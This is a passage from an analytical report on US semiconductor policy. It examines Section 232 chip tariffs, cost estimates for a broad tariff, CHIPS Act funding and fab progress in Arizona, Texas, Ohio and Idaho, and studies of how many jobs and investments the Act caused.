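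In return, the United States offered lower tariffs. Taiwanese chipmakers that build in America can also import a limited amount free of Section 232 tariffs. The limit is 2.5 times a new plant's planned capacity during an approved construction period and 1.5 times its capacity once the plant is finished.

Take a company building a fab that will process 20,000 wafers a month:

During construction: 2.5 × 20,000 = 50,000 wafers' worth of imports a month

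After completion: 1.5 × 20,000 = 30,000 wafers' worth of imports a month

The finished fab makes 20,000 wafers itself, so the company can supply American customers with 50,000 wafers' worth of chips tariff-free both before and after the fab opens. To sell more without paying tariffs, the company has to build more capacity.

The allowance has two weaknesses. During construction it depends on planned capacity, so a company could announce a large fab and build it slowly unless Commerce enforces the construction period. It is also worth little now, because the current tariff exempts most chips used in America and the administration has not imposed the broad tariff it promised.

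### Have the threats worked?

Supporters of tariffs can point to TSMC, which in July 2026 added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, enough for four more facilities. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) calls this a result of the deal with Taiwan. TSMC's earlier increase, in March 2025, also came while Trump was threatening tariffs, though before Commerce opened its investigation.

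The timing fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. The Commerce Department negotiated the deal and has an interest in crediting it. Rising demand for AI chips also gave TSMC a reason to expand. The July pledge may count toward the $250 billion, so adding the two could double-count the money.

Critics' doubts about pledges are reasonable here, because a company that fears a tariff has good reason to announce a decade of plans at once, including fabs it would have built anyway. It therefore matters what a company must do to earn an exemption. The Korea Times reports that Lutnick offered relief to companies that produce in the United States, while Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* says the relief is for companies that "commit" to do so. An exemption for promises would be easier to exploit than a CHIPS grant tied to milestones.

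Changing tariff rates are another problem. A fab takes years to build and longer to pay for itself, but a president can raise, lower or end a Section 232 tariff by proclamation. In less than two years, chipmakers have faced a threatened 100% rate, a 25% rate with wide exemptions, and a promised new tariff at an unknown rate. Taiwan's vice premier said in July that even the 10% Section 301 rate was not final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026).

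This uncertainty probably encourages companies to pledge fabs more than to build them. A pledge helps protect a company against a possible tariff at little cost, but a company that builds a fab because of the tariff loses money if the next president repeals it.

### What a broad tariff would cost

The largest cost would probably fall on AI data centres. CCIA estimated in June that ending their exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year. It started with the share of data centre spending that goes on computing equipment (78%), multiplied it by the share of that equipment that is imported (80%), and then applied the tariff:

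78% × 80% × 25% = 15.6%

A data centre would therefore cost 15.6% more to build. CCIA then assumed how many projects companies would cancel, delay past 2030 or move abroad. For big technology firms using their own money, which account for 60% of planned spending, it assumed 10%. For developers that rely on debt (30% of spending) it assumed 40%, and for the rest 20%:

(60% × 10%) + (30% × 40%) + (10% × 20%) = 20%

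A fifth of planned spending comes to about $450 billion over five years, or $90 billion a year. In October, CCIA doubled the estimate to about $180 billion a year, based on larger spending plans for 2027 to 2031.

The 15.6% figure comes from simple arithmetic and is reasonable if buyers bear the whole tariff. The 20% figure is much less certain because it depends on CCIA's guesses about how companies would react. CCIA also counts each dollar of lost spending as a dollar of lost GDP, although by its own figures about 62 cents of that dollar goes to imported equipment. It justifies this by adding back the profits of American chip designers and the knock-on effects on other businesses. Stan points out that CCIA's members would pay the tariff.

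Long and Ostertag use a different method to estimate the cost of a 25% tariff on all imported chips. They assume the tariff would raise technology prices by 22.6% and cut purchases by 26%, or $12.5 billion, which is 3.2% of the country's stock of computing and communications equipment. Earlier research links a 1% fall in that stock to a 0.06% fall in GDP, so GDP would be 0.19% lower in the first year. The loss would reach $1.6 trillion over ten years. It would be $497 billion with a 10% tariff and $4.4 trillion with a 50% tariff.

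This model probably exaggerates the price effect. Chips are only part of a laptop's cost, so a 25% tariff on them does not raise the laptop's price by 22.6%. But the $12.5 billion figure covers only chips imported on their own, so it leaves out the cost of taxing servers and phones.

The claim that tariffs cost the Treasury nothing is also doubtful. ITIF's *US Semiconductor Tariffs Could Reduce GDP Growth by $1.4 Trillion* (2025) estimates that a 25% tariff would raise $21 billion over ten years but reduce other tax revenue by nearly $186 billion. The second figure depends on ITIF's forecast of slower growth. Even if that forecast is wrong, companies that build fabs to avoid the tariff can claim the 35% tax credit, so the Treasury pays for part of their construction.

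A broad tariff could also make those fabs more expensive. Trump's proclamation says the country makes too few advanced lithography and etching machines for its own needs, but it also allows for tariffs on chipmaking equipment. Without an exemption, a company building in Arizona would pay more for the machines it has to import.

The administration argues that depending on imports is risky too. In the proclamation, it warns that a break in supply could strain American industry and the military. Neither estimate includes the value of avoiding such a break. Both also leave out the benefits of new fabs and the tariff relief that Lutnick has promised to companies that build in the United States, so they probably overstate the cost of his version of the tariffs.

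That reply is stronger for the long run than for the next few years. Most of the announced fabs are still years from opening, as ITIF notes, so buyers would pay the tariff before they could buy American chips instead. The administration could spare them by keeping the data centre exemption, but that would remove much of the pressure to build. Limiting relief to companies that are building fabs in the United States, as in the Taiwan deal, would keep more of it.

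## What has been built, and how much of it did the Act cause?

The $13.1 billion that Commerce had paid out by April 2026 was 42% of the direct funding it had awarded. Without Intel's $7.9 billion, the share is much lower:

($13.1 billion − $7.9 billion) ÷ ($31.2 billion − $7.9 billion) = 22%

According to GAO, 11 companies other than Intel had completed 24 milestones, all by the contractual due date and about half by the date they had originally expected. Another 125 milestones were still in progress, nine of them past their expected date.

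The figure of nine may understate the delays, because Commerce can agree to new dates. It gave one company two more years to finish two projects so that it could first build another plant elsewhere, which could open sooner. GAO does not name the company, but the description fits Micron, which decided in 2025 to build a second memory fab in Idaho before its first in New York.

### The leading-edge sites

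TSMC and Intel both make leading-edge logic in Arizona. The table gives the production date each company first announced for each fab and the fab's later status. N4, N3 and N2 are TSMC's 4-, 3- and 2-nanometre processes, and A16 and A14 are the generations after them. Intel's 18A competes with TSMC's newest processes.

| Fab | Node | First production date | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first | N4 | 2024 | In volume production since late 2024 |
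| TSMC Arizona, second | N3 | 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third | N2 and A16 | End of the decade | Under construction since April 2025 |
| TSMC Arizona, fifth | Not announced | None | Under construction since December 2026 |
| Intel Arizona, Fab 52 | 18A | 2024 | Operating since October 2025 |
| Intel Ohio, first | Not settled | 2025 | 2030 or 2031, as of February 2025 |
| Samsung Taylor, Texas | 2-nanometre | Second half of 2024 | 2026, as of October 2025 |

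Commerce certified TSMC's first Arizona fab as complete in June 2025, making it the first project under the Act to reach completion. TSMC had said that spring that the fab's yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, was comparable to that of its fabs in Taiwan. Apple expects the fab to make more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). That is a substantial volume, but one device can contain several of these chips, and Apple has not said what share of its supply comes from Phoenix.

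The second fab is about a year behind its first schedule. TSMC (2022) planned to start production there in 2026, then delayed it to 2028. In January 2026 it moved the start up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). The building was finished in 2025, but TSMC still has to install equipment and get the line to make usable chips consistently, and customers still have to test their designs on it.

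AMD has tested server processors made in Phoenix and plans to make its next generation there on the 2-nanometre process, but it has given no date.

Intel's Fab 52 makes laptop processors of Intel's own design. In October 2025 Intel's finance chief said yields were good enough to supply customers but too low for normal profit margins. In Ohio, Intel has put off its first fab by at least five years, and in July 2025 it said it would slow construction further.

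Samsung had trouble finding customers for its Taylor fab until July 2025, when it signed a $16.5 billion contract with Tesla. Elon Musk said the fab would make Tesla's AI6 chip for cars and robots. The contract gave Samsung a reason to finish the fab, which it then planned to open in 2026.

Micron, the memory maker, said in late 2025 that its first new Idaho fab would produce wafers in mid-2027. It broke ground in New York in January 2026.

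### TSMC's pledges

TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona four times:

| Date | Total pledged | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | First fab |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | Second fab |
| April 2024 | More than $65 billion | Third fab |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Three fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | Four more facilities |

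On 4 December 2026 Trump joined TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, to break ground on the fifth fab. Wei said that TSMC was investing an additional $100 billion, and Trump put the new total at $365 billion. TSMC then explained that Wei had meant the $100 billion announced in July. "TSMC's official investment in Arizona remains US$265 billion", the company wrote, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026).

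The White House stood by $365 billion when Reuters asked about the difference. But TSMC also gave $265 billion in its announcement of the ceremony, according to the Taiwanese news site SETN's *張忠謀圓夢！台積亞利桑那5廠動土 黃仁勳也來祝賀* (2026). Since TSMC would spend the money, $265 billion is the correct total unless the company announces more.

Even the $265 billion is planned spending. TSMC expects to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plants and equipment worldwide in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026). At that rate, $265 billion would use up the company's entire capital budget for more than four years, leaving nothing for Taiwan, Japan or Germany. TSMC has not published a year-by-year schedule for Arizona, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is keeping to the plan.

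### What still depends on Taiwan

In October 2025 Nvidia showed the first wafer of its Blackwell AI processors from TSMC's Phoenix fab, but the chips still needed advanced packaging in Taiwan, where TSMC joins them to stacks of memory. Until the United States has enough packaging capacity, a blockade of Taiwan could stop the supply of finished AI processors even if every fab in Arizona kept running.

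GeekRadar reports that TSMC started early construction work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026, but doesn't say which chips the plant will package or when. Amkor, an American packaging company with a $407 million award under the Act, is also building in Arizona and has said it will start production in early 2028.

The newest nodes will also reach Arizona late. TSMC began volume production of 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan at the end of 2025, and its third Arizona fab should start making them in volume by the end of the decade. TSMC plans to introduce its A14 process in 2028 but has given no year for using it in Phoenix. In April 2025 the company said about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips would be in Arizona once it completed the $165 billion plan. Most of the rest would stay in Taiwan.

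Taiwanese policy explains part of this gap. Officials there said in late 2025 that chipmakers should keep their overseas fabs two generations behind the best technology at home, a rule they call "N-2". TSMC also develops its new processes in Taiwan. The research centre it plans in Arizona could help engineers improve processes there, but it would not by itself let the United States develop the next node if Taiwan were cut off.

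### A fifth of the world's leading-edge logic?

Commerce estimated that the projects it funded would raise the US share of leading-edge logic manufacturing from zero in 2022 to 20% by 2030, according to GAO. In a May 2024 report, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which lobbies for chipmakers, and Boston Consulting Group forecast a 28% share by 2032, but they counted all logic made on processes below 10 nanometres, a broader category.

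Commerce was already using the 20% figure in February 2024, so both forecasts predate TSMC's two $100 billion increases, which should raise the American share, and Intel's decision to delay its Ohio project until at least 2030, which should lower it. Much of TSMC's extra capacity will open too late to affect the 2030 share, so it may not offset Intel's delay.

The forecast also depends on what "leading-edge" means in 2030. N4 was close to the best process available in 2022. If the term covers every process at least that good, all the fabs in the table count once they open. If it means only the newest one or two generations, TSMC's first fab will not count, and its second may not either. The American share would then depend on TSMC's third fab, Intel's 18A line and Samsung's plant in Taylor, and 20% by 2030 would look optimistic.

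### Why fabs open late

GAO found that a new fab takes two to five years to start operating even when things go well. Companies have also run into four problems.

Samsung and TSMC both delayed fabs while they waited for CHIPS Act awards. Commerce also required applicants to show support from state and local governments, which some could not get, according to *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025).

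In July 2023 TSMC said it had too few skilled workers to install equipment in its first Arizona fab, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan. It expected production to slip to 2025, but production began in late 2024. The shortage could get worse as more fabs open. A 2023 industry report estimated that more than half of the new chip jobs expected by 2030 might go unfilled.

Intel slowed its Ohio project because it did not have enough customers to fill the fab. A CHIPS Act award reduces the cost of a fab but does not bring in customers. Without them, a company can lose more by opening a fab than by delaying it, because the equipment loses value whether or not it is making chips.

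Micron needed a long environmental review for its New York site and broke ground more than three years after announcing the project. By contrast, TSMC asked the government to speed up permits for its third Arizona fab, got its air permit and started construction in April 2025, ahead of plan, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab; Commerce Secretary visits Phoenix site* (2025).

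The wait for awards was the only delay that came from the programme itself. Demand probably explains the largest difference between the sites, since TSMC has been moving its dates earlier for its customers while Intel has been delaying its own.

### What it costs to make chips in Arizona

Published estimates of the cost gap range from under 10% to 50%, partly because they measure different things. In March 2025, TechInsights estimated that processing a wafer cost TSMC less than 10% more in Arizona than in Taiwan. Most of the cost of a wafer is equipment, which costs about the same everywhere, and a modern fab needs few workers per wafer. In July 2025, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said AMD's chips from Arizona would cost between 5% and 20% more. Her figure is the price to a customer, so it also depends on how much of the extra cost TSMC absorbs.

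TSMC's accounts suggest a larger gap. The company has said that its overseas fabs could reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points over the next few years. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs. Suppose the overseas fabs bring in 20% of revenue and the margin in Taiwan is 60%. To pull the company's margin down by 3 points, the overseas margin would have to be 15 points lower:

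3 ÷ 20% = 15

Making $100 of chips would then cost $55 overseas and $40 in Taiwan, a gap of 38% of the Taiwan cost. If overseas fabs brought in less revenue, the gap would have to be larger.

New fabs look especially expensive because they carry the full cost of their equipment before they reach full output. TrendForce reported that TSMC's Arizona subsidiary lost NT$14.3 billion (about $440 million) in 2024. The subsidiary made a small profit in early 2025. The long-run cost gap is therefore probably smaller than it appears in the early accounts, but it is still large enough for a subsidy to matter, particularly to a company with lower margins than TSMC.

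### Jobs and the timing of the Act

The most careful test of what the Act caused looks at jobs. Erten and colleagues, whose study the National Bureau of Economic Research issued as a working paper in January 2026, compared employment across American counties from 2015 to early 2025. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

Effect = change in affected counties − change in comparison counties

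The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a national recession. It gives the right answer only if employment in both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. To make this assumption more plausible, the economists gave more weight to comparison counties whose earlier trends matched those of the affected counties.

They compared 149 counties that already had chip facilities with counties that had other high-tech employers. They also compared 83 counties that had fabs with counties that had only other kinds of chip facility.

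| | Chip counties and other high-tech counties | Fab counties and other chip counties |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chip jobs per county | 110 (12.7%) | 180 (11.8%) |
| Affected counties | 149 | 83 |
| National total | 16,390 | 14,940 |
| Extra construction jobs per county | 136 | 203 |

The national totals rest on the assumption that few of the jobs came at the expense of other counties. *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten and colleagues, 2026) estimates a further 15,000 to 30,000 indirect jobs, mainly in construction, but many of the separate estimates behind that range are not statistically significant. An earlier abstract of the paper gave 28,000 to 35,000. The indirect figure is therefore much less settled than the direct one.

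Hiring jumped around June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill with similar subsidies, and levelled off after Biden signed the Act in August 2022. The economists conclude that companies hired because they expected the subsidies. Shares in chipmakers with American plants also rose unusually fast on 19 May 2021, the day after Senator Chuck Schumer filed the earlier bill. In July 2021, GlobalFoundries announced a $1 billion expansion in New York, with about 1,000 jobs, at an event with Schumer.

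The chip shortage could also explain the hiring in both comparisons, because it would have raised hiring more in places with chip plants than in places without them, even if Congress had done nothing. Erten and colleagues reply that the shortage was already acute in late 2020, so companies had no obvious reason to wait until May or June to hire. They also find no similar rise in Canada.

The timing is good evidence that subsidies mattered, but the Canadian comparison is weaker. Canada's chip and electronic component industry employs fewer than 17,000 people, and the economists' German data are hard to interpret. The estimate of about 15,000 jobs seems plausible, but some of those jobs may be due to the shortage, because companies may need several months to decide that a shortage will last, find workers and train them.

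*Where the CHIPS Fall*, a 2026 paper by Wu and Liu from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, examines Maricopa County, which received the largest investments and includes Phoenix and Intel's Arizona fabs. It finds large job gains overall but no measurable net change in chip manufacturing jobs, because existing plants cut about as many workers as new ones hired. This is a smaller effect than the other study found, but they can both be right, since the other study averages many counties and this one covers a single county where Intel was cutting staff. Still, the Boston result shows that a new fab's hiring is a poor guide to the net change in chip jobs.

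Neither study measures whether the Act caused any particular leading-edge fab to be built. Commerce paid nothing for manufacturing projects until late 2024, and many of the jobs in the national study are at older plants.

### Would the companies have built anyway?

All four projects that anchor the leading-edge logic programme predate the Act. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and Intel its new Arizona fabs in March 2021. Samsung chose Taylor that November, and Intel chose Ohio in January 2022. Critics can fairly say the Act did not create these plans.

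But the companies made them while expecting government help. TSMC said in 2020 that it was acting on an understanding that the federal government and Arizona would support the project. Intel postponed its groundbreaking ceremony in Ohio in June 2022, while the bill was stuck in Congress, and held it in September after Biden signed the Act. The delay suggests that Intel would have built more slowly or on a smaller scale without the Act, but it does not prove that Intel would have cancelled the fab, because the company had an interest in pressuring Congress.

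Politicians have overstated how much investment the awards caused. In *Statement from President Joe Biden on Final CHIPS Award for TSMC*, Biden (2024) said the award would "spur" $65 billion of investment. TSMC had already pledged $40 billion of that by December 2022, before Commerce invited applications. The award itself can account for at most the other $25 billion, which paid for a third fab. TSMC (2024) announced that fab on the same day as the award's preliminary terms, and also cited strong customer demand.

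The tax credit is more likely to have prompted the second fab, because it was already law when TSMC announced the project and did not depend on winning an award. It may also matter more for the latest expansion. TSMC's $6.6 billion award is 2.5% of the $265 billion plan, far too little to explain all of it. A 35% credit on a fab with $20 billion of qualifying costs would be worth $7 billion, more than the entire award.

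TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab 27 days before the deadline to start construction and qualify for the credit. The timing suggests that the credit may have influenced the decision, but TSMC also had strong demand for AI chips from American customers. Both could have played a part, since demand can make a new fab worthwhile and policy can influence where the company builds it.

The Act probably had its greatest effect on location and timing between 2021 and 2024, when American fabs cost more and companies could not yet count on the AI boom to fill them.
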